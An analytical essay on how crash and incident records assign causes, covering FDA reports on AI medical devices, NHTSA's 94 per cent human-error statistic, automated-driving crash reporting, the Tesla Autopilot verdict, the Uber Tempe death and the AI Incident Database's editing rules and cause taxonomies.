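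Babic and colleagues treat the HeartFlow report as a sign of over-reporting, because the company told the FDA about a failure that it didn't attribute to its device. Liability alone would be expected to reduce reporting. The legal duty to report, or caution, may outweigh the fear of a lawsuit when a company decides whether to file. That fear could still affect what the company writes in the narrative, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

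A researcher who counts event types would conclude that most problems with AI devices are malfunctions, while one who reads the text of the reports would put more weight on the people using the devices. Neither method gives a good estimate of how often malfunctions and user-related problems occur. More than 98 per cent of the reports concern fewer than five devices, so the reporting habits of two or three companies could dominate the result. The reporter's occupation is missing from 30 per cent of the AI reports, compared with 13 per cent of reports on devices in general. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also counted 458 malfunctions among 489 events, but it used the same kind of FDA report, so its count would share any bias in the coding.

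How often a cause occurs also doesn't show how much harm it does. Babic and colleagues cite an analysis of MAUDE reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that user errors and the way people use AI devices in practice were particularly likely to cause harm. If so, a regulator who looked only at the large number of malfunctions would pay too little attention to training and to how staff work with the software. A user error may still result from the design. In one of their invented examples, a program reports a patient's risk of diabetes as log odds, a scale that most people can't easily convert to a probability. Doctors could repeatedly misread it while the algorithm worked perfectly, so there would be no malfunction to report.

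Some AI failures can't be seen in a report on a single patient. If a program gives someone an 80 per cent chance of having a disease and the person turns out to be healthy, the program may still have been right about the odds. But if it gives 100 patients an 80 per cent chance each and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly unreliable, and no single report would reveal that. MAUDE's records are likely to miss such design problems whatever the liability rule, while an expired test strip is easy to describe.

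### Deaths filed as something else

The event type can be wrong even about whether the patient died. The person filing the report must choose "death" if the device might have contributed to the death or if the cause of death is unknown. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) used language-processing software to search the written accounts for deaths that the event type didn't show. They put the number at 31,552, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *23% of medical device deaths not labeled as deaths in adverse reporting system*.

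That was about 17 per cent of the device events that ended in death, according to a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The 23 per cent in news headlines appears to be a share of a smaller group, the reports that mentioned death but that the filer had put in another category.

These figures are evidence that the coding is unreliable, but not necessarily that companies were protecting themselves. A manufacturer has an obvious reason to prefer "malfunction" to "death", and ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, warned that under-reported deaths could keep dangerous products on the market longer. But the companies left the deaths in the text, where anyone could find them, which suggests they may not have been trying to hide them. Some filers may have had good grounds for thinking that the device played no part, in which case the rule didn't require "death".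 Others may have misunderstood the form.

The opposite mistake also occurs. Babic and colleagues found only two death reports among the 943 they examined, both for the glucose monitor. In one, the patient's spouse later made clear that the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the patient had many health problems and nothing pointed to the device as the cause. DarioHealth still coded both as "death", which it would be unlikely to do if fear of liability determined every code.

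A useful test would compare the reports one company files about products with different exposure to lawsuits. Liability would be a plausible explanation if the company attributed similar failures to user error more often when patients could sue over the product, and if independent engineers disagreed with its stated causes more often for those products.

### Claims, incident reports and death certificates

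Another group of people fills out death certificates, using another set of categories. *Medical adverse events in the US 2018 mortality data* found 4,620 deaths in which the underlying cause was an adverse event of medical care. Of these, 4,030 were complications of a procedure "without misadventure", 503 involved medication and 87 were medical or surgical misadventures. None had a device as the underlying cause. But MAUDE contains tens of thousands of reports of patients who died, though in many cases the device may have had nothing to do with the death.

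| Record | Categories in use | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, accepted claims before 2005 | error or mishap | mishap, 86% |
| New Zealand, primary-care injuries after 2005 | mostly kinds of treatment | medication, 38% |
| US reports on AI devices, 2010–2023 | death, injury or malfunction | malfunction, 91% |
| US deaths from medical care, 2018 | complication, medication, misadventure or device | complication without misadventure, 87% |

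The rows cover different events, so the differences between them can't measure bias. They do show that it would be misleading to treat a percentage from one of these records as the share of medical harm that people or machines cause. "Misadventure" makes up 2 per cent of the American deaths, and "error" made up 14 per cent of the New Zealand claims, but proving an error was one of only two ways to get compensation under the New Zealand scheme.

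Malpractice claims and hospital incident reports should differ for similar reasons. A patient who sues for negligence has to allege that somebody fell below a standard of care, and usually sues only over a serious injury. Claims should therefore more often involve poor judgement, missed diagnoses and surgical mistakes. A nurse who fills in an incident report needn't accuse anyone, and can report a near miss that the patient never hears about. Incident reports should more often involve problems that staff notice on a shift, such as falls, wrong doses and broken equipment. In the invented case of the wrong dose, the patient might allege that the nurse failed to check the software's suggestion, while the nurse might report that the software mixed up pounds and kilograms.

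### Does protecting reports change them?

In 2005, the same year as New Zealand's reform, the United States tried to make such reports safer to write. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, a hospital can send its reports and analyses to an outside patient safety organisation, and the law generally keeps that material out of lawsuits. The law doesn't protect the patient's chart or other records the hospital keeps for separate purposes.

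It is hard to find out whether the Act changed what staff write. Hospitals choose whether to take part, and those that do may already have had more open staff. Because the protected reports are confidential, outsiders cannot compare them with earlier reports or with malpractice claims about the same events. A rise in the number of reports would not show whether the cause labels had changed, and the rise in New Zealand does not show this either.

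The Act might even make the public record more one-sided, much as companies can when they leave reports unwritten. In the wrong-dose case, the patient's lawyer could obtain the chart, which shows what the nurse did, but the hospital's analysis of why it had dropped the second check might stay in the protected file, even if it was thorough and honest.

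## Why do road-crash records so often name the driver?

For years, American officials said that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes. The figure comes from a single survey, whose organisers warned readers not to treat it as a count of causes. Some people who later quoted the figure had a stake in blaming drivers, although the survey's researchers had no obvious one.

### The last failure before the crash

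Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to find out what happens just before crashes. From July 2005 to December 2007, its researchers listened to emergency radio and tried to reach crashes before the police cleared the road. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, took photographs and recorded at least 600 items of information per crash. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) used 5,471 of these crashes to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. Every crash in the sample happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and involved at least one car or other light vehicle that needed towing.

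The researchers treated a crash as a simplified chain of events. They identified the critical event that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car crossing into another lane. They then chose a "critical reason", the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain. They listed anything else that might have made the crash more likely as an "associated factor". A crash could have many associated factors but normally had only one critical reason.

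According to NHTSA's summary *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the road or weather in 2 per cent. They couldn't determine the reason in the remaining 2 per cent. The summary also warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault.

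Coders assign the critical reason for a crash by following a written rule for when to stop tracing causes. They work backwards from the collision and stop at the first failure they find. Drivers steer and brake until the last moment, so that failure will usually be theirs.

One of NHTSA's examples shows how much the critical reason leaves out. A woman in a pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan in heavy rain, felt the back of the truck slip and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researchers recorded the worn tyres and the wet road as associated factors. They gave the critical reason as a driver's decision error, "too fast for conditions", although someone trying to prevent another crash might have started with the tyres.

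The coders could assign the critical reason to something other than the driver. In another example, a woman drove through a stop sign because leaves and branches completely covered it, and the coders assigned the critical reason to the road. But when a driver turned left across traffic while headlight glare obscured the oncoming car, they recorded a driver error, "misjudgment of gap or other's speed".

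The national estimates are consistent with this habit. About 205,000 of the crashes happened in rain, but slick roads were the critical reason in only about 26,000, and fog, rain or snow in about 2,000. Rain may not have contributed to many of the 205,000. But each crash gets only one critical reason, so a coder who attributes a skid to driving too fast for a wet road can't also list the wet road.

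The 2 per cent figure for vehicles is even less reliable. The researchers didn't inspect vehicles in detail, so they mostly found faults visible from outside, in parts such as tyres and brakes. NHTSA cautions that the figures may not represent internal faults.

Liability is a poor explanation for the 94 per cent figure. Drivers had a reason to play down their own mistakes when researchers interviewed them, which would have lowered the figure. NHTSA wanted to know which crashes new technology, such as lane-departure warnings and stability control, might prevent, so it made sense to look at the last few seconds before a crash.

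### From "last failure" to "root cause"

NHTSA's warning had little effect, including within the agency. In January 2016 its head, Mark Rosekind, said that a "human mistake" was the critical factor in 94 per cent of fatal crashes, according to FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016). In 2017 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* repeated the claim and said that automated vehicles could reduce deaths by addressing the "root cause".

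That wording is wrong in two ways. The critical reason usually comes at the end of a chain of events, not at the start like a root cause. The survey also wasn't a study of fatal crashes. Fewer than 1 per cent of the drivers in it died, and nearly half were uninjured.

A Maine resident argued in testimony on a state bill that no data showed that vehicle inspections made roads safer. The resident attached NHTSA's summary and gave the share of crashes "caused by mechanical failure" as 2 per cent, but the researchers behind that number hadn't inspected the vehicles in detail.

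Road-safety campaigners objected that the figure discouraged cities from redesigning dangerous streets. In Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020), Leah Shahum of the Vision Zero Network called it a myth that was "literally killing people". In January 2022 Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said it absolved everyone except drivers, including the Department of Transportation itself. NHTSA promised to change the wording on its website, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. The idea was still in use in May 2026, when a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Congress' belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries*, supported a national law on self-driving cars partly on the ground that human error causes over 90 per cent of collisions.

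The critics have a good example of what a different stop rule can achieve. In 2022 an Amtrak train hit a dump truck at a crossing in Mendon, Missouri. The NTSB found that the crossing's design made approaching trains hard to see and made it difficult for heavy trucks to stop, and it didn't blame the truck driver. According to Homendy, that finding enabled the state's governor to address safety at 49 other crossings.

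An older American study has been misread in a similar way. Researchers in Indiana in the 1970s also found that human behaviour played a part in most crashes. One of them, David Shinar, later complained that people cited the work "for the wrong reason", according to the human-factors website Visual Expert. The study had identified behaviour without which the accident would not have happened. Under that but-for test, the pickup crash could count towards both the drivers' total and the vehicles', so if drivers played a part in 94 per cent of crashes, other factors could still have played a part in more than 6 per cent.

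The figure also can't show how many crashes automation would prevent. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, re-examined more than 5,000 of the survey's case files. The institute assumed that self-driving cars would avoid crashes caused only by failures of perception (23 per cent) or by an incapacitated driver (10 per cent). The other two thirds might still happen unless developers programmed the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving companies, replied that the assumption was wrong and put the avoidable share at 72 per cent, according to Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020).

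Insurers fund IIHS, and the companies in the other group sell automation, so both sides have some stake in the answer. But they disagree mostly about how developers will program the cars. Both could accept the survey's codes and still reach these different totals.

### What police officers write down

A police officer, rather than a specialist researcher, records most crashes on a form, often while also dealing with injured people and blocked traffic. American forms differ between states, but they commonly have fields for each driver's actions, such as speeding or failing to give way, and separate fields for the vehicle and the road. Many of the listed driver actions are also traffic offences, so an officer who has decided to ticket a driver already has a cause to enter.

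Britain introduced a more flexible form in 2005. Officers could choose up to six contributory factors from a standard list and mark each "very likely" or "possible". A record could now list both a speeding driver and a slippery road, but it still depended on what the officer noticed and believed at the time.

Shinar and two colleagues compared police reports with in-depth investigations in *The Validity of Police Reported Accident Data* (1983). The police were reliable on basic facts, such as where a crash happened and how many vehicles it involved. They recorded much less about vehicle defects, problems with the road and the condition of the drivers. If that is typical, a database built from police forms will underreport causes that take investigation to find, and a driver's visible mistake will often be the best-documented cause.

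The officer's account also depends on who can talk. A driver who hits a pedestrian usually survives, while the pedestrian may be dead or unconscious. NHTSA's researchers interviewed "surrogates" for drivers who were too badly hurt to speak, but a surrogate may not have seen the crash. The researchers also hurried to the scene because they expected people to rethink events after leaving it, "and possibly alter them". A survivor who expects a lawsuit has a reason to alter their account. This could affect the label either way, because two surviving drivers can each blame the other.

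Insurers use police reports when they decide which driver was at fault, although they can reach their own conclusion. Courts often restrict the use of these reports. California, for example, generally bars accident reports from evidence at trial, much as federal law does with NTSB reports, but the officer can still testify about what they saw. Since most claims settle without a trial, a police report can affect who pays even where courts would exclude it.

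American car insurance offers a possible test of whether liability affects these labels. Under no-fault insurance, which about a dozen states use, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries up to a limit, whoever caused the crash. If fear of liability shapes what drivers tell the police, drivers in those states should have less reason to shift blame after minor injuries. Researchers have mostly studied whether no-fault insurance makes people drive less carefully. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) found that it was associated with more fatal crashes, while David Loughran of RAND found no such effect in the same year. Both studies measured how many crashes happened, so they don't show whether the police explained them differently.

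Colorado abandoned no-fault insurance in 2003, so the test suggested earlier for small-aircraft accidents could also be applied to road crashes there. Independent coders would label crashes from before and after the change, using photographs and measurements but not the drivers' statements. If the gap between their labels and the police officers' labels grew in Colorado after 2003 but not in neighbouring states, liability would be a plausible reason.

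### The car industry's news service

Car makers took an interest in newspaper accounts of crashes long before incident databases existed, as the historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). In the early 1920s, American newspapers often treated motorists as the villains when a car killed a pedestrian, especially a child. In 1923 more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. The proposal failed, but it alarmed the industry.

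The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, a manufacturers' trade group, then offered newspapers a free service. Reporters sent in the basic details of a local accident, and the chamber sent back a ready-to-print article. According to Norton, these articles shifted blame towards pedestrians.

In this account, the industry mainly feared regulation and lost sales, so the account isn't direct evidence about lawsuits. But it does show how easily an interested party can supply a cause label. A reader in 1925 would have seen an ordinary news story in a local paper, with no sign that a trade group had written it. If several papers blamed careless pedestrians, they might all have been printing the chamber's version.

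Pedestrians might also have been careless in many of these accidents. To show that the service distorted the record, a historian would need to compare its articles with police or coroners' files on the same deaths.

### What companies must report about automated driving

Today the government gets some of the same information directly from manufacturers. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes involving either Level 2 driver assistance or an automated driving system. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. An automated driving system can do all the driving, at least in some conditions.

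A company must report within five days of learning about a crash in which

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an air bag went off; or
- any vehicle needed towing, if the company's vehicle had an automated driving system.

Companies with automated driving systems must also send monthly reports on many crashes that damaged only property. For a Level 2 car, a crash that requires a tow truck but causes no injury and sets off no air bag doesn't have to be reported, so crash totals for the two groups aren't comparable.

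The order applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch the system on during that period also counts. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash because the driver grabbed the wheel, or the system switched itself off, just before impact.

Automation can be engaged during a crash without being responsible for it. If a human driver runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi, the robotaxi's company may have to file a report even though the automation may have done nothing wrong. Counting these reports as failures of self-driving cars is much the same mistake as treating the critical reason as a cause.

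The order requires a company to act on an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, without waiting to verify it. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can be fined $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. In May 2026, NHTSA described the reports as a primary source of information about possible defects.

A company that reports a crash to NHTSA can ask it to withhold three items from the public as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. These items would probably help an outsider most in working out why the crash happened. They would also help a plaintiff's lawyer, although trade secrets are a legitimate concern and NHTSA can refuse requests. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to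 NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that the redactions can hide critical details.

Under earlier versions of the order, some companies also misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the records. These errors matter for cause labels because the law and the public expect a Level 2 driver to watch the road.

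The third version took effect on 16 June 2025 and is due to last until April 2028, though Congress may change the arrangement sooner. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety before a House subcommittee, warned that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, the bill for national rules on self-driving cars, would require less extensive crash reporting and let manufacturers hide details.

### Benavides v. Tesla

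In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver, McGee, 67 per cent responsible. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

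Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups also filed a brief against the verdict, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

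The case shows how much money can depend on a cause label. The $42.6 million was Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million in total compensation. Tesla would therefore have saved about $1.3 million for each percentage point of responsibility it shifted to McGee, and it would also have avoided the punitive damages if it had persuaded the jury that he was solely responsible. Tesla argued that driver error, not a defective design, caused the crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*.

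That argument served Tesla's interests, but it had some basis in fact. McGee took his eyes off the road while driving a car that required him to watch the road. NHTSA's survey would probably have recorded a driver's recognition error as the critical reason, without anyone at NHTSA considering damages. The NTSB, an independent agency, also reached a conclusion that helped Tesla after a driver crashed a Model 3 into a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman. It found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

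The jury's percentages don't measure causation either. Benavides would probably have lived if McGee had looked up, and perhaps also if the car had stopped itself or made McGee pay attention. The jury had to assign shares of responsibility that added up to 100 per cent, but the causal contributions of a driver and a car's design needn't add up that way. An incident database that recorded the driver's 67 per cent share as "driver error" would be treating a judgment about who should pay as a finding about what caused the crash.

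### One death in Tempe, four records

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but she wasn't watching the road. The system at first had trouble identifying Herzberg. Once it identified her, it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car and then failed to take the right evasive action, according to IIHS.

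Different institutions recorded the death in different ways.

| Record | Whom it names | What its authors had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe police, June 2018 | the operator | whether the person in the driver's seat could have avoided the crash |
| NTSB, November 2019 | the operator as probable cause; Uber, Herzberg and Arizona's transport department as contributors | what led to the crash and how to prevent another |
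| Prosecutors, 2019–2023 | the operator, with no charges against Uber | whom they could prove guilty of a crime |
| AI Incident Database, Incident 4 | Uber, as both developer and deployer | which organisations built and used the system |

The police changed their minds as they gathered evidence. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the collision would have been hard to avoid because Herzberg had stepped out of the shadows. By June, detectives had found that Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme, and they called the crash "entirely avoidable". A database editor who used only the first week's news might have recorded the pedestrian's carelessness as the cause.

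The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because of her phone, and didn't mention Uber in that finding. It then listed failures at Uber, which had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the automation seemed to work. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the state's weak oversight of testing.

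Prosecutors had a narrower task. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Proving that one person watched a phone is much easier than proving that a company's poor safety culture amounts to a crime. The criminal record therefore describes Vasquez's conduct in detail but covers little of what the NTSB criticised at Uber.

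The AI Incident Database gives nearly the opposite impression, because its main fields record who developed and who deployed the system. Its definitions, quoted in *From Incidents to Insights*, allow the deployer to be an individual, so editors could perhaps have listed Vasquez, but they listed Uber, which had chosen to test the car on public roads. Someone who read only those fields wouldn't learn that an operator was in the car.

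Civil liability explains little of this variation. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, before any of these records was final, so naming the operator could no longer save the company much money in that claim. The threat of criminal charges and the risk to Uber's reputation remained. But the police, the NTSB and the prosecutors each had ordinary professional reasons for naming the parties they did.

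Vasquez is also an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had a real chance to prevent the death and was looking at her phone. But Uber had given her a monotonous job that people do badly, and had not checked well enough that she was doing it.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) use the Tempe crash in *What's my role?* to demonstrate a way of recording both the operator's responsibility and the company's. An analyst fills in statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, and specifies which kind of responsibility is meant. The same record can then include both "The operator is causally responsible for not braking" and "Uber had the role of supervising its operators". The analyst also looks for tasks that a company assigned to nobody, assigned twice or failed to communicate. The method is partly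 intended to stop operators from becoming liability sinks.

Unlike most incidents in the AI Incident Database, the Tempe crash had official investigation reports to support that kind of analysis. *From Incidents to Insights* describes a 2022 study by Carl Macrae that used the available accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones.

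## How do AI incident databases record causes, and who supplies them?

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) usually have only a few news articles and perhaps a court filing to work from when there are no official reports like those on the Tempe crash. The basic record lists who built the AI system, who used it, who suffered harm and which systems were involved. Editors don't have to name a cause, but readers may infer one from those names. Separate coding schemes classify causes, but they cover only part of the database, and the people who apply them usually work from the same articles.

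### How a court filing became Incident 1558

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court that cited invented legal authorities and misquoted others. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, describes partner Andrew Dietderich's letter of 18 April apologising to the judge. The firm attributed some of the errors to AI "hallucinations", or false material generated by an AI model. According to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*, it also admitted that its standard review had missed the mistakes. Both contributing factors, the AI tool and the failed review, therefore come from the firm's own account.

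The October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor uses this case as a worked example. An editor following the guide would

1. check that the source describes a specific event in which an AI system helped to produce harm or near harm, and that the database doesn't already have an entry for it;
2. save the source as a "report", keeping its text, title, author and date as published;
3. write the entry itself, which has a title, a neutral description of about 500 characters, a date, and the names of the parties and systems; and
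4. compare the finished entry with the source, looking for claims that the source doesn't support.

A later apology, lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event becomes another report under the same incident number. *Incident 1558* in the AI Incident Database has three reports, and its fields read roughly as follows.

| Field | What the editors entered |
|---|---|
| Title | "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors" |
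| Date | 9 April 2026, when the firm filed the motion |
| Alleged developer | generative AI developers |
| Alleged deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell; Andrew Dietderich; law firms; lawyers |
| Alleged harmed parties | the court; another law firm; clients of lawyers; insolvency practitioners; liquidators; the parties to the case |
| Implicated systems | the firm's AI-assisted drafting workflow; two general classes of system |

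Editors add classes such as "law firms" so that researchers can find similar incidents. This entry's developer field contains only a class. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to use a law firm's client list or the popularity of products to guess who made an undisclosed tool. This is sensible, since a wrong guess would link a company to a failure it had nothing to do with. But it means that the entry names a firm and one of its partners among the users without naming a developer.

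Legal duties may have contributed to this imbalance before any editor saw the case. Lawyers answer to the court for what they file, so the court needed to know who was responsible for the motion. It had no comparable need to know who made the software. The editors then applied the same standard of evidence to both fields and could name who was responsible for the motion, but not who made the software.

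The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the developer is unknown in almost half of incidents. Liability probably isn't the main reason, because *From Incidents to Insights* found that most incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, whose creators often hide their identities.

The deployer field covers people who chose, operated, authorised or used a system, so the tag on Dietderich doesn't show which of these he did, or whether he did more than apologise for the firm. The failed review has no field, so a reader would have to look for it in the description or the attached articles.

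A fairly small group of people decides which sources reach the AI Incident Database (AIID). In March 2025 it held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, with one to 58 reports per incident. *From Incidents to Insights* found that most submitters had sent in a single report, a handful had sent in hundreds, and the most active were current or former AIID editors. The reports come from many publishers. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues counted about 1,200 source websites.

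### The but-for test

An event belongs in the database only if an AI system was "implicated" in it, meaning that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the system. In the wrong-dose case, a nurse without the software would probably have worked out the right dose by hand, so the system is implicated. Atherton and McGregor give the contrasting example of a company whose AI project exposes employees' data through ordinary access controls. AI was the purpose of the project, but no AI component caused the leak, so the database excludes the event.

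An event can pass the test without any software failure. Under the guide, an "AI system" can include the people who operate the software and the workflow around it, so the hospital's dosing system could still be implicated if the nurse had misread a correct suggestion. Deliberate misuse also qualifies, as when a fraudster clones someone's voice with a tool that works as its maker intended.

Sometimes nobody can answer the but-for question. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently. They expect some facts to remain unavailable even if reporting becomes compulsory, because a company may not have kept the relevant logs. Editors therefore judge what is probable from the evidence they have.

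The rule for near harm affects which causes appear in the database. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, editors can record a near harm, because something outside the system prevented the injury. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, they usually can't. The database therefore leaves out many near misses in which good design prevented the harm. A nurse who catches a wrong dose is harder to classify, because she could count as an outside rescuer, like the worker, or as one of the system's safeguards if the hospital made her check part of the procedure.

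### Where the law enters an entry

Editors start each new entry from a baseline source. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor rank primary public documents first and independent journalism second. Primary documents include court filings, regulators' notices, recall reports, official investigations and company disclosures. They can establish directly what an institution did and when, but Atherton and McGregor warn that they may be "self-protective about responsibility" and recommend combining them with journalism where possible. A plaintiff's complaint is a court filing, so an entry that starts from one may initially reflect the plaintiff's choice of whom to sue.

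Legal outcomes also determine how firmly editors word an entry:

- While a lawsuit is pending, the claims in it remain alleged.
- If a company admits the event, editors state the event as fact but stay cautious about any cause or harm that is still in dispute.
- If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, they state the finding and, where useful, say who made it.
- If the company settles without admitting anything, the underlying wrongdoing remains alleged.

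The last rule exists because a settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true. After the verdict over the Autopilot crash in Key Largo, an editor could report the jury's finding directly. If Tesla had settled the case without an admission, the editor would have had to keep writing "allegedly". A law that made settlement more attractive could therefore leave more entries worded as allegations, even if the crashes were identical. The entries would still name the same company, but a researcher who counted only the firmly worded ones would get a lower total.

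Editors don't always apply the wording rules strictly. The published title for the Sullivan & Cromwell case includes "Reportedly", even though the firm admitted its errors and the guide's model title for the case uses the unqualified wording that the motion "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors".

The names editors give driving systems can also record a legal fact. Editors use "driver assistance systems" if the human driver remains responsible for supervising the car, or if the source identifies an assistance feature. They use "automated driving systems" for technology that does the driving itself. Atherton and McGregor want to stop editors from accepting a marketing name as a technical description, and the distinction tells readers what the driver was supposed to be doing. But responsibility for supervision depends partly on traffic law. If a country made manufacturers responsible while a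 system was switched on, an editor might move the same software from one class to the other.

According to the guide, an incident title summarises claims that the sources support and is "not a finding of legal liability or technical causation". The actor fields are also labelled "alleged". Researchers shouldn't treat the number of entries under a company's name as a measure of its culpability, since a company may have many entries just because it sells many products or editors once tagged it too freely.

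### From "responsible" to a list of actions

The guide's definitions of "developer" and "deployer" have also changed. *From Incidents to Insights* quotes the older definitions, which were in use when its researchers downloaded the data in March 2025.

| Field | Older definition | October 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | those "responsible for producing either the parts or the whole intelligent system" | those who "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced" the technology |
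| Deployer | those "responsible for the intelligent system when it is deployed in the real world" | those who "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" the system |

The older wording did not specify which sense of "responsible" it meant. An editor naming who was responsible for the dosing software in use might have chosen the hospital because it bought the software, or because it would have to pay. Under the new wording, the editor decides based on what people did, which should make the field less dependent on liability rules, although applying "authorized" still requires some knowledge of who had the authority.

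The new definition of "deployer" also makes it easier to list individuals. If a hospital selects software and a nurse uses it, both fit the deployer field. For the Tempe crash, an editor using the new definition would have good reason to list the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, alongside Uber. If more individuals appear in the field after October 2026, the new definition alone could explain the increase.

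Old and new practices will coexist for years because the new guide applies to new entries and those that editors actively revise, but piecemeal rewriting of the archive is discouraged. Under the guide, editors should also remove uninformative "unknown" tags, such as the AI Incident Database's *unknown large language model developer*, and enter either a class of developer or nothing. This could reduce the number of developers recorded as unknown even if none have been identified. Anyone comparing cause labels before and after a change in the law would have to use dated copies of the database and know which rules editors were following at the time.

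### Coding a mistaken arrest

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people might classify the same incident differently.

In October 2017 a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, with a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer. Facebook's software translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him, then released him once they realised the mistake. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, and the police found the photograph threatening because attackers had used bulldozers before. The Guardian's *Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest* (2017) reported that Facebook apologised.

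*Incident 72* in the AI Incident Database lists Facebook as both developer and deployer, but doesn't list the police as either. Under the new definition, an editor might add the police, since they arguably used the translation when deciding to make an arrest.

**Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF)** classifies technical causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) uses Incident 72, a Facebook mistranslation, as its worked example. The annotator starts with the system's goal, translation, which is obvious from any article about the case. The annotator then checks which technologies and failures earlier annotators recorded for other translation incidents, and uses that history and their own expertise to infer how this system probably worked and why it failed. Each label is marked either "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential",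 meaning probable. For the mistranslation, an annotator might enter "generalization failure", which broadly means that a system copes badly with inputs unlike those it learned from, and mark it as potential because Facebook hadn't published the technical cause.

This approach has two safeguards against distortion. Annotators can record several causes for an incident, and the first 41 incidents averaged 3.8 technical failure causes each. Annotators also save the passage that supports each label and can explain their reasoning, so readers can see where the label came from. But many labels are educated guesses, and 51 per cent of those in the first batch were only "potential". Because annotators consult earlier labels on similar incidents, a mistaken guess could spread from one record to the next.

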